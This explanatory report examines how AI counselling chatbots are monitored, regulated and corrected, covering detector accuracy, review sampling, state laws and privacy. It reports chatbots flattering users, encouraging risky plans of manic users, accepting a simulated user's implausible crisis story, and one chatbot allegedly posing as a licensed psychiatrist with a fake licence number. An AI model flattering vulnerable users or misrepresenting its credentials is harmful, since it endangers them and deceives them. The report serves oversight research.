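A detector's sensitivity is the share of true problems it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless cases it leaves unflagged. In *Automated Safety Testing and Reporting Application for Conversational Safety Monitoring*, Szoke, Hutzler and colleagues (2026) measured both for ASTRA, a system that gives an OpenAI model a whole transcript and asks which of eight problems the transcript contains.

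Three clinicians wrote 100 imaginary conversations between users and AI therapists. They were asked to make about half of the problems obvious, such as a detailed suicide plan, and half subtle, such as a remark that life is pointless. Human raters then decided which problems each conversation contained. The table gives ASTRA's results for four of the eight problems, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

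| Problem | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| User shows signs of self-harm | 1.00 (0.84–1.00) | 1.00 (0.95–1.00) |
| User thinks of harming others | 0.94 (0.71–1.00) | 0.98 (0.92–1.00) |
| AI responds badly to a user's thoughts of self-harm | 0.74 (0.54–0.90) | 1.00 (0.95–1.00) |
| AI is rude, repetitive or otherwise inappropriate | 0.68 (0.46–0.85) | 0.99 (0.93–1.00) |

According to counts derived from the published figures, ASTRA found all 21 users who showed signs of self-harm, but only 17 of the 23 conversations in which the AI responded badly to such signs. Noticing a mention of suicide is probably easier than judging that a warm, fluent reply was wrong. A reply may be bad because it fails to ask something, such as whether the user has the means of suicide at home.

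Szoke and colleagues rightly caution that the results do not show ASTRA is ready for real services. The numbers are small, and the users clinicians imagined may express themselves more clearly than real ones. A system that picks out sessions for trainees' supervisors did worse on recordings of real people. Sharma, Gupta and colleagues (2026) report in *Pedagogical AI in Mental Health* that it judged risk correctly in 14 of 22 interviews, which came from depression research rather than therapy sessions.

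#### Scoring ordinary skill

Most poor counselling is not dangerous, so a service may also want software to score how well a counsellor, human or AI, uses the intended methods. Pillai, Roach and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Scaling Therapy Supervision*, using transcripts of real therapy for people with serious mental illness. Two expert supervisors rated 30 sessions on a 60-item scale. Three AI models, small enough for a clinic to run on its own computers, rated the same sessions.

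The experts agreed with each other at 0.71 on the kappa scale, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The researchers' preferred model agreed with the experts at 0.46. It did best when it had to find relevant passages in the transcript before scoring, and when it considered six items at a time instead of all 60. Larger models might do better, but agreement of 0.46 is too low for a supervisor to pass or fail anybody on the software's score for one session.

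The scores were more useful for comparing groups. In a separate trial, the model scored cognitive behavioural therapy sessions higher than supportive conversations on all five skills it checked, and four of the differences were statistically significant. It also gave higher scores for social skills training in weeks seven and eight, when the treatment manual calls for it. A service could therefore use such scores to notice that its chatbot had stopped setting homework after an update, and then ask a clinician to read some of the conversations.

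### One million conversations

A detector that looks accurate in a test can still produce mostly false alarms when the problem is rare. Suppose a service has a million conversations, and 1,000 of them (0.1%) contain a serious problem. If its detector has the same sensitivity as ASTRA has for bad replies about self-harm, 0.74, it catches 740 of the 1,000 and misses 260.

The other 999,000 conversations are harmless. A detector with a specificity of 0.99 would wrongly flag 1% of them, or 9,990, and one with a specificity of 0.95 would wrongly flag 49,950. ASTRA made no false alarms for this problem, but with so few transcripts its true specificity could be as low as 0.95. The table shows the reviewers' workload at each specificity, assuming each flagged conversation takes ten minutes to check.

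| | Specificity 0.99 | Specificity 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Serious problems caught | 740 | 740 |
| Serious problems missed | 260 | 260 |
| False alarms | 9,990 | 49,950 |
| Share of flags that are real | 6.9% | 1.5% |
| Hours to check every flag | 1,790 | 8,450 |

At the lower specificity, a reviewer would find one serious problem in about every 68 flagged conversations. People watching for rare events tend to lose concentration, so she might also miss some of the 740 problems the detector had found. The detector itself could miss between 100 and 460, given the confidence interval for ASTRA's sensitivity.

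Szoke and colleagues suggest that a monitoring system should perhaps lean towards false alarms, as smoke detectors do. Suppose the company in the example set its detector to flag more freely, so that it caught all 260 problems it had been missing but its specificity fell from 0.99 to 0.95. Reviewers would have to read about 40,000 more false alarms, which is roughly 26 hours of work for each additional problem caught. That work would be well worth doing if it prevented a suicide, but it would be wasted if the user had closed the app and nobody could contact her.

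The right threshold also depends on what a flag does. If it only adds a conversation to a reading list, a false alarm takes ten minutes of a clinician's time. If flags stop conversations, false alarms take away support that thousands of people were using, as happened to Grow Therapy's clients with panic symptoms. A service can use a low threshold for reading and a higher one for interrupting.

ASTRA was much better at recognising suicidal users than at judging the replies to them, so a better way to find bad replies about suicide may be for software to pick out the conversations with suicidal users and for clinicians to read them all. If one conversation in 100 involves a suicidal user, there are 10,000 such conversations in the million. Clinicians could read these in about 1,670 hours, slightly less than it takes to check the flags in the first column. They would see the bad replies that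 the detector had missed, as well as those it had caught. This works only if software finds suicidal users as reliably in real conversations as it did in the test, and any conversations it picked out by mistake would add to the reading.

### Why some of the sample must be random

After checking all the flags, the company in the example would know that it had caught 740 serious problems, but not whether there had been 1,000 altogether or 5,000. To find out, it would have to look at the 989,270 conversations that the detector did not flag. A random sample gives each of them the same chance of selection, so the share of serious problems in the sample is a fair estimate of the share in all of them. Multiplying that share by 989,270 gives an estimate of the number missed.

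The sample does not have to be large to measure common problems. If the chatbot flatters users in 5% of unflagged conversations, a random sample of 400 will usually give an estimate between about 3% and 7%. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would take about 67 hours. Repeating the review every few months would show whether flattery was becoming more common.

Rare problems are much harder to count this way. The 260 missed cases are one in about 3,800 of the unflagged conversations, so a sample of 1,000 has a 77% chance of containing none. Even if it contained none, by the rule of three there could still be nearly 3,000 missed cases. Clinicians would have to read about 38,000 conversations to find ten missed cases on average, which would take more than 6,300 hours.

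They can save most of that time by sampling at random from a group in which the problem is more likely. Suppose again that all the serious problems are bad replies to the 10,000 suicidal users. The detector for bad replies would have passed about 9,200 of those conversations, including the 260 missed cases, or about one in 35. A random sample of 350 from this group should contain about ten of the missed cases, and reading it would take less than 60 hours. The company would still need a smaller sample from the other conversations, in case its software had failed to recognise some suicidal users.

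#### Correcting the software's scores

Random samples can also correct automated scores. In the study by Pillai and colleagues, experts had rated only 30 sessions, and another 288 had scores only from the software. The researchers used the 30 to estimate how far the software's scores were wrong on average, then adjusted the result for the rest:

corrected average = software's average on the unrated sessions + (experts' average − software's average on the rated sessions)

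Suppose the software estimates that therapists handled 80% of the items properly in the unrated sessions. Its estimate for the rated sessions is also 80%, but the experts put the figure at 72%. Subtracting that 8-point difference gives a corrected average of 72%. For the model the researchers preferred, the actual correction was only one percentage point. Another model scored therapists far too highly when it gave its scores before its reasons, and needed a correction of 24 to 28 points. The researchers needed the experts' ratings to tell which model was more accurate.

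This method works only if the sessions that experts rate are typical of the rest. If clinicians rate only the conversations that software has flagged, the service will learn how the software errs on bad conversations and apply that correction to good ones. Thirty sessions can correct an average based on 60 items per session, but they would almost certainly include no example of a dangerous event that occurs once in 1,000 conversations.

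#### What a review rate means

Anyone reading a company's safety figures needs to know how the company chose which conversations to review. In the example with a specificity of 0.99, clinicians who read every flagged conversation would find serious problems in 6.9% of them, compared with 0.1% of all conversations on the service. If they read 1,000 random conversations instead, they would have a 37% chance of finding no serious problems. The company could then truthfully report that clinicians had reviewed 1,000 conversations and found no serious problems, even though 1,000 conversations in its records had them.

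A service that reads both kinds can combine them by weighting each result by the size of its group. Suppose that software flags 10% of conversations and that reviewers find 20% of those to be poor, along with 5% of the unflagged ones. The overall rate is

(0.10 × 20%) + (0.90 × 5%) = 6.5%

These figures fit the fourfold difference that Grow Therapy reported, though the company's actual figures may have been quite different. Unflagged conversations contribute 4.5 of the 6.5 percentage points, so a team that read only flagged conversations would miss most of the poor work.

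#### Choosing people as well as conversations

A random sample of conversations isn't a good way to find harms that build up slowly. Somebody who has 200 conversations a month is 200 times as likely to appear in the sample as somebody who has one, which helps a little, but the reviewer sees only one of those conversations. To find these harms, a service should also choose users at random and read several weeks of each person's conversations in order.

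Reviewing one user's conversations over time takes longer per person, so the service might read only the first and last conversations of each week and open the rest if something has changed. The reviewer would look for things that no single transcript can show, such as a friend the user used to mention and no longer does. If the user also fills in a weekly questionnaire, the reviewer can compare the scores with the transcripts. If the scores worsened during a month of cheerful conversations, the service would have reason to ask the user how she is, and to doubt that anyone could have noticed the change from the transcripts alone.

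## Who answers for an AI counsellor's work, and who may read its conversations?

A trainee's supervisor shares legal responsibility for the trainee's work, and clients agree in advance that the trainee will discuss them with the supervisor. In most AI counselling, no clinician has that responsibility for any user, although users or a state can take the company to court. Company staff may read conversations under terms that few people have studied. Some American states now ban AI therapy and others require warnings and crisis referrals, but only a few require a clinician to check what the AI writes.

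### What a human supervisor takes on

A supervisor can be liable for a trainee's mistake in two ways. She may have been negligent herself, for example by giving bad advice or ignoring signs that the trainee was struggling. She may also be vicariously liable, which means answering for the negligence of someone whose work she directs, even if she did nothing wrong herself. Vicarious liability usually falls on the employer, though courts may extend it to a supervisor who controls the work. If Dana had failed to ask her suicidal client about means of suicide at home, his family could have sued Dana, the clinic and the supervisor.

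The supervisor is also a gatekeeper. If Dana kept missing signs of danger, the supervisor could require more training, refuse to approve her hours, or recommend that her programme dismiss her.

When a client is dangerous, responsibility can pass quickly to the supervisor, but involving a more senior person doesn't always make anyone safer. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a patient at a University of California clinic, told his psychologist that he was going to kill a young woman. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him, and they held him briefly and let him go. The psychologist's superior, a psychiatrist, then ordered that nobody take further steps to detain him. Two months later Poddar killed the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. Her parents sued both men, among others, and in 1976 the California Supreme Court ruled that therapists must take reasonable care to protect a person whom their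 patient seriously threatens, which can mean breaking confidentiality to warn that person.

Outside such emergencies, supervision and confidentiality are fairly compatible. The client knows that the counsellor is a trainee and who the supervisor is, and has agreed to any recording. The supervisor has the same duty of confidentiality to the client as the trainee.

### Who has these duties when the counsellor is an AI?

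The American Academy of Arts and Sciences volume suggests that who answers for an AI counsellor's work depends on whether the AI is therapy. If it is, the responsible human is a licensed clinician who prescribes it, monitors whether it works and deals with any harm. If it is more like a friend or companion, the case for a responsible clinician is weaker. Jacobson gives developers and researchers the primary responsibility for safety, at least at first.

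The treating therapist is the obvious candidate to answer for a tool that clients use between therapy sessions. Grow Therapy's tool, for example, alerts the therapist in a crisis. But the therapist did not choose the model and can't rewrite its instructions, so she has much less control over its work than a supervisor has over Dana's.

When people use an app without a therapist, only the company answers for the app's work. Woebot's founder, Alison Darcy, describes her company's safety procedures in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences volume. The chief clinical officer, the head of regulatory affairs and a paid outside physician formed a safety committee that met regularly to assess reports of harm. Staff had to report a serious event within 24 hours of learning of it. Most chatbot users have had much less protection than this, but the committee oversaw the product and did not follow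 individual users' cases.

Darcy reports that over 1.5 million people used Woebot and that the company detected no serious adverse events. This can't mean that nothing serious happened to any of them. About 14 in every 100,000 Americans die by suicide each year. If each user had the app for just one month, at that rate we would expect

1,500,000 × 14 ÷ 100,000 ÷ 12 ≈ 17 suicides

during that month, even if the app had no effect and its users were no more distressed than average. A death during use would normally count as a serious adverse event, whatever caused it. The company almost certainly had no way to learn of most of them. A supervisor usually finds out if a trainee's client dies.

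A general-purpose chatbot has a company behind it, but usually no one in a clinical role. The company that runs an app may also rent its model from a developer, and each can then blame the other for a dangerous reply.

#### Responsibility without control

Having a clinician review a chatbot's conversations could make it harder to hold the company responsible. Suppose she has 30 seconds to check each exchange and misses a harmful one. The company could argue that its chatbot didn't cause the harm because she should have caught the mistake. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in her position a "moral crumple zone", because she absorbs the blame for a system she barely controlled.

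Manatt Health's *Health AI Policy Tracker* (2026) describes a California bill that would stop AI companies from using this argument. A Missouri bill would make excessive reliance on AI a form of malpractice. By mid-2026, states had introduced about 20 bills on liability for AI tools, and none had passed.

In May, Pennsylvania used an older law to sue the makers of Character.AI for practising medicine without authorisation, after one of the company's chatbots allegedly claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist and gave a made-up licence number. The state doesn't need to prove that the chatbot injured anybody. If the state wins, a company could be held to the same rules as an unlicensed human, but no court had ruled on the question when Manatt Health wrote.

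### What state laws require

The table compares the main laws.

| Law | Does it ban AI therapy? | Must a professional review the AI's work? |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois, 2025 | Yes | Yes, for the limited uses it allows |
| Nevada, 2025 | Yes, if the system is specifically programmed for it | Yes, for session notes and some reports |
| Utah, 2025 | No | Only if the company wants a particular legal defence |
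| California, 2025 | No | No, only disclosure and crisis procedures |
| Vermont, 2026 | Yes, unless a professional approves the service | Yes |
| California, 2026 (children) | No | No, but an independent auditor checks the company |
| New York, 2026 (children) | No, but it bans some chatbot features | No |

#### Laws that ban AI therapy

The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* allows only licensed professionals to offer therapy to the public. A professional can use AI for paperwork and support such as preparing notes, but keeps "full responsibility" for everything the system produces. The professional must approve any treatment plan the AI writes. The AI may not communicate therapeutically with clients, even if the professional reads every word. Fines go up to $10,000 per violation.

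The act also forbids professionals from letting AI "detect emotions or mental states". Read literally, this covers software that flags suicidal clients, one of the more promising uses of AI in oversight. Legislators may not have intended that, but a cautious clinic could switch such software off.

The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) prohibits companies from offering a system "specifically programmed" to do what would count as professional mental health care if a human did it. Clinicians may use AI only for administrative tasks, and must independently check the accuracy of any session notes it organises or summarises. These limits also cover people who counsel as part of their training, so in Nevada they would apply to Dana. A company faces a penalty of up to $15,000 per violation, and a clinician answers to her licensing board.

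Both laws restrict products built for therapy more clearly than they restrict the chatbots most people use. Illinois exempts self-help materials that don't claim to offer therapy, and a general-purpose chatbot is not specifically programmed to be a therapist. A psychologist in Chicago therefore couldn't give a client something like Therabot, even if staff read all of its replies, but the client could still tell ChatGPT about her panic attacks at home with nobody reading the conversation.

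Five more states followed in 2026: Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont (Becker's Behavioral Health, *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026*, 2026). Tennessee's law is narrower than the others, as it only bans AI systems that present themselves as qualified mental health professionals. Vermont's comes closest to clinical supervision, because a professional has to approve what the AI provides. It also has an exception for studies with ethical approval, according to Manatt Health, so Vermont could allow a trial like Therabot's to find out whether professional review works.

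California nearly joined them. SB 903, a bill on AI and mental health professionals, would have banned AI from providing or advertising therapy, according to *California Legislature Moves to Ban Dangerous AI Therapy Bots*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office. LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026) records that the bill passed the Senate 40 to 0 and the Assembly 74 to 1 before the governor vetoed it on September 30.

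#### Utah's optional defence

The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2025) let companies offer mental health chatbots. The chatbot must disclose that it is an AI before someone first uses it, when they return after more than seven days, and whenever they ask. The company may not sell users' messages. It also may not use them to choose which advertisements to show, unless the advertisements are for the chatbot itself.

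The company has a defence if the state accuses it of practising without a licence, provided it has filed a detailed safety policy and followed it. The policy must explain how licensed therapists take part in developing and reviewing the chatbot, how the company responds in real time to acute danger, and how it puts users' safety ahead of profit. Therapists don't have to read any particular conversation. The defence doesn't protect the company if a user's family sues for negligence.

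The policy must also describe testing to ensure that the chatbot's output is no riskier than therapy with a licensed human. This standard is sensible but hard to meet. Suppose 8% of clients get worse with human therapists. To show with reasonable confidence that a chatbot's rate is no more than two percentage points higher, a trial would need roughly 2,300 people in each group, whereas Therabot's trial had 210 in total.

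#### Disclosure, crisis procedures and children

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers companion chatbots, meaning systems that can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over time. If users could mistake the chatbot for a human, the company running it must tell them it isn't one. The company must also have a procedure for suicidal users that includes referring them to a crisis service, but the bill doesn't require a professional to read any conversations.

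From July 2027, each company must report every year how many crisis referrals its chatbot made. That number will be hard to interpret. A company with 10,000 referrals might have a sensitive detector, many users in danger, or a chatbot that sends people to a hotline when they complain about an exam. The count also leaves out users in danger whom the detector missed.

Other states have passed similar laws. Ten of the 12 chatbot laws that Manatt Health counted in the first half of 2026 require companies to detect and respond to signs of self-harm or crisis. Oregon's law lets people sue for $1,000 per violation, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026).

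California added stronger rules for children in September 2026. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that a company must alert the parents if its chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. From July 2027, the California Legislature's *SB 1119* (2026) also requires risk assessments and independent child safety audits, and the lead auditor must certify the results under penalty of perjury. This puts a named person's signature on the company's safety work, much as a supervisor signs for a trainee. But the auditor certifies whether the company follows its policies, and has no duty to any child who uses the chatbot.

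New York's law, signed on October 28, regulates what chatbots do with children but not who checks the chatbots. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) describes a dozen kinds of prohibited feature. The attorney general can sue, and a court could order the company to pay damages, shut the chatbot down or destroy data. Companies must also use several methods to check age, according to *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* (LaCasse). The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

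A state court could act as a gatekeeper by removing an unfit chatbot from service. But it would act after a violation, whereas a supervisor is supposed to stop an unfit trainee before she treats clients alone.

### Professional guidance and the FDA

In a November 2025 health advisory, the American Psychological Association advised people not to use chatbots and wellness apps as a substitute for a qualified professional. It also called for better evidence and stronger protection for young and vulnerable users. Its ethical guidance for psychologists, from earlier that year, leaves the final decision with the psychologist, who should not simply accept what an AI recommends. That guidance is close to the Illinois position on responsibility, but it can't bind a technology company.

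The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat a condition. Products sold for general wellness often fall outside the FDA's rules even when people use them in much the same way, as the American Academy of Arts and Sciences volume points out. A company can therefore avoid review partly by being careful about what it claims.

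In November 2025 the FDA's advisory committee on digital health discussed how to distinguish companions from mental health devices. The agency had not then authorised any generative AI device for mental health. According to Manatt Health, UpDoc announced in late June 2026 that the FDA had cleared its product, the first with a language model that talks directly to patients. It adjusts medication doses within limits the patient's clinician has set. So the FDA is willing to let an AI work between appointments when a clinician has defined the task, but this clearance does not cover counselling.

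### What companies tell users about human readers

OpenAI said in August 2025 that a small trained team would read a ChatGPT conversation if the company's software detected a user planning to harm someone else. The team could ban the account, and could contact the police if the threat was imminent. ChatGPT directed users at risk of harming themselves to crisis services, and OpenAI said that it was not reporting such cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. The following month, the company added alerts for parents who had linked their account to a teenager's. Trained staff reviewed signs of acute distress before any alert was sent.

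In its privacy notice for Gemini, Google has warned users not to type anything they wouldn't want a human reviewer to see. According to the 2025 version, Google separated conversations from the user's account before reviewers saw them, and could keep reviewed conversations for up to three years even if the user deleted the originals.

Woebot repeatedly told users that nobody would be reading their messages in real time. This was true, and an important warning for anyone who expected rescue. But staff did review some transcripts afterwards, including ones in which software had detected worrying language. A user in distress could easily take the warning to mean that nobody would ever read their messages. The company would have done better to say in the same message that staff might read the conversation later.

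Many people seem to expect something closer to a therapist's confidentiality from an AI counsellor. Utah's law defines a mental health chatbot partly as one whose conversations resemble confidential conversations with a therapist. American courts usually can't force a therapist to reveal what a patient said in treatment, but that protection doesn't automatically extend to a chatbot. In July 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that a court could require the company to hand over users' most sensitive conversations.

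Agreeing to a long list of terms is also a poor substitute for the consent that Dana's client gave. Under the Illinois act, a professional who uses AI with a recorded session must get the client's written consent to that specific use, and accepting general terms of use doesn't count.

### Would people say less if they knew?

People will probably disclose less to an AI counsellor if they know a person may read the conversation, though nobody has measured this effect for AI counselling on a large scale. In a 2014 experiment by Gale Lucas and colleagues, volunteers answered personal questions from an animated interviewer. Those who believed a computer controlled it were less afraid to disclose things and showed more sadness than those who believed a person did.

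Carol Ford and colleagues (1997) give a rough idea of how much a promise of confidentiality affects patients. They played 562 Californian teenagers a recording of a doctor's appointment. When the doctor promised confidentiality, 46.5% said they would be willing to disclose sensitive information, compared with 39% when the doctor didn't mention it. After an unconditional promise, 72% would have gone back to the doctor, compared with 62% after a promise with exceptions. Human review of dangerous conversations would be one such exception to an AI counsellor's promise of confidentiality.

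Suppose that telling people about human readers reduces disclosure by the same proportion, from 46.5 to 39. If *a* is the share of suicidal users who get adequate help after telling a chatbot without reviewers, and *b* is the share with reviewers, then review helps more people overall only if

39 × *b* > 46.5 × *a*

If the chatbot alone helps 60% of those who tell it, reviewers would have to raise that to about 72% just to make up for the people who now say nothing. Reviewers could do this, but not if they arrived a day late. The people who fall silent may be the ones in most danger, in which case reviewers would have to do better still.

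### The case for review, and the case against

The case for human review is clearest when software has detected danger and no person has acted. According to a lawsuit by the parents of Adam Raine, the 16-year-old after whom California named its 2026 law, OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of his messages to ChatGPT for self-harm. OpenAI denies that it caused his death. If a counselling service had received even a few such warnings about a client, a supervisor would have had to decide what to do and might have had to explain that decision later. Reviewers also find mistakes that software isn't set up to detect, as when Therabot's staff noticed the chatbot giving medical advice.

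But people may have chosen a chatbot because they couldn't face telling a person. A reviewer may also make things worse, for example by calling the police and bringing armed officers to the home of someone who was frightened but safe. Parents are usually the right people to tell about a suicidal child, but a counsellor would first want to know whether the child was hiding from a violent father. Somebody with the training and the time has to read the conversation and make that judgement before an automatic alert goes out.

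Reading conversations is also expensive. Manatt Health describes a new Medicare programme for chronic conditions, including a behavioural health track, that pays at most $180 to $360 per patient per year. Reading eight weeks of one user's conversations at Therabot's rate takes about 130 minutes, which costs $108 at $50 an hour, not counting the cost of care. Darcy warns that when proper safety governance costs too much, companies may be tempted to act as if the rules didn't apply to them.

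How much privacy users lose depends on why the company reads their conversations. Reviewers checking how often a chatbot flatters people don't need to know who the users are, so they can read conversations without names or account details, although some stories would still identify the person. To help someone in danger, the company has to be able to trace and contact her. A company that removes every identifier before review, as Google described, can learn from a suicidal user's conversation but can't telephone her. Keeping the identifiers would let the company reach her, but it would then have to protect a record that links her name to very private disclosures.

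## Where does the comparison between an AI and a trainee fail?

The comparison works fairly well for finding mistakes but badly for what happens afterwards. A trainee can carry a correction to her next client, wants to keep her licence, and is usually good at tasks close to those she has mastered. None of this is true of an AI system unless the company that runs it does extra work. But the company can also do things no supervisor can, such as putting the system through the same difficult conversation a hundred times before any client has it.

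### The argument for supervising AI like a clinician

Williams, Zannone and Mateen (2026) make the strongest case for the comparison in *Alignment Plausibility*. They argue that society relies on three things to ensure that human therapists practise safely: professional codes that state what a good therapist values, training that instils those values, and supervision that continues after training. They want an equivalent of each for AI.

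Some AI companies train models on written statements of values, known as constitutions, which are the equivalent of a professional code. Williams and colleagues find them too general to guide clinical decisions. A constitution may include an instruction to care about users' wellbeing but not one to sometimes withhold reassurance. If a man who is afraid of lifts asks a chatbot every morning whether he should take the stairs, for example, a kind "yes" helps him avoid lifts for another day.

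Training then has to get those values into the model. One method uses a second AI model to judge replies against the constitution, and a third to imitate those judgements on a large scale. Each step can go wrong. For example, if the judging model has itself learned to please users, it may approve flattering replies. So Williams and colleagues also want oversight that follows users over weeks and detects when the system's behaviour drifts from the stated values.

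Williams and colleagues call a convincing account of all three "alignment plausibility". The name comes from biological plausibility, a manufacturer's explanation of why a new medical device should work. A regulator would ask for a similar explanation of why a chatbot should be safe, with evidence from before and after release. Williams and colleagues admit that the science needed to check such an explanation is much less developed than physiology.

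The three parts support one another. Reviewers need written values as an agreed standard for judging replies, and those values achieve little if nobody checks the replies. But the argument also assumes that supervision detects drift in human therapists.

### Does supervision detect drift?

Many licensed American therapists have no supervision, although Williams and colleagues describe it as universal. They cite two sources for what supervision does, a textbook and *Empirical research in clinical supervision*, a review that describes the evidence for supervision as weak. The review also excluded studies that used supervision only to ensure that therapists delivered a treatment properly, which are the studies most likely to show whether supervision detects drift.

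Waller and Turner (2016), in *Therapist drift redux*, define drift as failing to deliver a treatment properly despite having the training and resources to do so. For example, a therapist might plan to ride a lift with a client who fears lifts, but see him sweating and settle for standing in the lobby. Both would feel better, but the client would still be afraid of lifts. Waller and Turner call the evidence that supervision directs effective therapy "very limited". They also cite studies in which supervisors rated their supervisees' skills more highly than independent judges or the supervisees themselves did.

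Supervisors can drift too, by skipping core parts of the job such as observing the therapist's work (Roscoe, 2021, *Conceptualising and managing supervisory drift*). In a 2002 survey that Roscoe cites, only 18% of 170 accredited British therapists reviewed recordings with their supervisor, and 6% had a supervisor sit in on a session.

Even weekly supervision may not prevent drift. *Therapist Drift from CBT is Associated with Substance Use Among IPV Offenders* (McElroy, Pezzino and colleagues, 2026) reports on 62 men in court-ordered treatment for partner violence. Their therapists had weekly individual supervision that included checklists of what they had covered, yet the therapist's drift was classed as high for 25 of the men (40%). That figure depends on the cutoff the researchers chose and on therapists' own reports. Supervisors did not use the drift scores to correct anyone, so the study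 can't show what would have happened if they had.

According to *Supervisor practice when guiding therapists working with depression*, therapists drift less from the treatment when it is closely monitored than they do in ordinary services. In *Restructuring Reward Mechanisms in Nicotine Addiction*, the treatment's developer listened to recordings and told therapists about any deviation before the next session. Therapists corrected the deviations and adherence improved over time, but this was a small pilot with no unmonitored therapists for comparison. Among the controlled trials in *The effects of clinical supervision on supervisees and patient outcomes in psychotherapy*, live supervision improved adherence compared with no supervision, but comparisons between different kinds of supervision had mixed results.

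Supervision can detect drift if somebody regularly compares recordings with a written standard, but there is little reason to expect a weekly chat about cases to detect it. Williams and colleagues describe ordinary supervision too generously, but their proposal for AI still holds because it is closer to regular checks against a standard than to a weekly chat.

#### Drift in a model

Models drift for different reasons than therapists do. Williams and colleagues write that a model will drift once it is in use, and cite *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023). In that study, GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 84% in March 2023 to 51% in June. But the study compared two versions of GPT-4 that OpenAI had released. Ordinary conversations do not alter a model's weights, the numbers set by training, so the decline did not come from bad habits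 picked up through practice, as a therapist's might.

Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) found a change in a setting closer to counselling. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, they tested how ChatGPT-5 responded to simulated users with delusions and conspiracy theories. An earlier test, in August 2025, had found about ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour. In October, under the same model name, that ratio was roughly reversed. The most likely explanation is an unannounced update, since the company can attach a new version to an old name, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) points out.

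The known remedy is to announce every update and repeat the same tests after it, but the company also needs to know how much the answers vary by chance. When Chen and colleagues repeated questions to the same version of a model, one model changed 2.8% of its answers and another changed 7.0%. On a test of 500 questions, that is 14 or 35 changed answers without any update.

### One fault, many users

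Dana's blind spot about brothers can affect only the clients she sees, whereas a fault in a model can affect everyone who raises the same subject with it.

If 1,000 counsellors have 15 clients each, and each counsellor has a 2% chance of a particular fault, such as congratulating people who stop their medication, about 20 counsellors will have it, which puts 300 clients at risk. If one chatbot with the same 2% chance of the fault serves all 15,000 people, the average number at risk is still 300, but there is a 98% chance that nobody is at risk and a 2% chance that everyone is. A health service can cope with a few bad counsellors at a time, but it would find it much harder to cope with the same fault affecting all 15,000 people at once.

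A shared fault is easier to find and correct, though, because a reviewer who notices it in the chatbot has found it for every user. If she notices a fault in one of 20 counsellors, the other 19 may still have it.

Software companies already limit the damage from common faults by releasing each update to a small share of users first and keeping the old version ready. A rare fault, however, may not appear until everyone has the update. A service could also spread its users across several models so that one model's fault reaches fewer people, but this helps only if the models have different faults.

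### Skills that don't carry over

A good record with several difficult clients predicts how a trainee will treat the next one better than it predicts how a chatbot will.

In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) had an AI model play users with five kinds of vulnerability: depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder, and insecure attachment. Each simulated user also wanted one of six things, such as reassurance or help with a risky plan. The researchers ran every combination three times on each of nine chatbots, for 810 conversations in total. Another AI model scored the replies for concerning behaviour.

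On average, the nine chatbots' replies were most concerning for users with psychosis or mania and least concerning for users with OCD. Two versions of Grok did about as well as the other chatbots with users who had OCD, but far worse with users who had mania. The models came from five companies, so using several suppliers would only partly protect against shared faults.

The riskiest replies would often have been good counselling for somebody else. Warm encouragement may help a man who has lost confidence after a redundancy, but it is risky for a man who has slept two hours a night for a week and wants to put his savings into an invention. Human therapists also do harm by being too nice, as the one in the lobby did, but their supervisors have seen it many times and know to look for it.

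Weilnhammer and colleagues told the simulated users to try to provoke failures, so the scores don't measure how often ordinary conversations go wrong. The chatbots are also now old, and newer versions in the study were generally safer than their predecessors, except for Grok. The lead researcher is a paid consultant to Microsoft's AI division, and another team member works there. Microsoft's chatbot was not among the nine tested.

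Some AI failures have no close equivalent in a trainee. In one of Kirgis and colleagues' conversations, ChatGPT-5 repeatedly encouraged a simulated user to get help until he said he was calling a crisis line. He then kept typing as he supposedly rode in an ambulance and arrived at hospital. The chatbot responded positively throughout, whereas any trainee would have wondered how he could still be typing.

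The best available remedy is to test how a chatbot responds to each kind of user and report each result separately, because a chatbot can do well on average and still be dangerous for manic users. But nobody can list every kind of user in advance.

### Learning from a correction

When Dana's supervisor stops the video where she changed the subject, Dana may realise that she does the same with another client when he mentions his father. Roscoe describes a model of supervision in which the supervisor deliberately guides the therapist through this process. The therapist looks back at what she did, works out why, tries something else, and sees how it feels. If this works, a comment about one client changes how she treats many others.

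When a reviewer marks a deployed model's reply as bad, engineers have to change something, because the model does not adjust itself. They have three main options.

| What engineers change | Who gets the correction | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt | Everyone who uses that product | The model may apply the instruction too widely, or ignore it |
| Memory (stored notes about a user) | Usually one user | The next user meets the same fault |
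| The weights | Everyone who uses the new version | Unrelated behaviour may change too |

Suppose reviewers complain that a chatbot agrees with everything users say about their families, and engineers add an instruction to question one-sided accounts. A woman then writes that her husband hits her, and the chatbot asks how he might see it. A supervisor giving Dana the same advice would not need to mention this exception.

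Changing the weights is even less predictable. *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (2026), which is about models that write software, warns that larger updates tend to have wider effects that engineers cannot easily predict or check. In its experiments, versions further from the original model scored worse. Smaller updates cause less forgetting, but when engineers merge one into the model, rounding can erase most of it. A company could therefore believe it had corrected its chatbot when hardly anything had changed.

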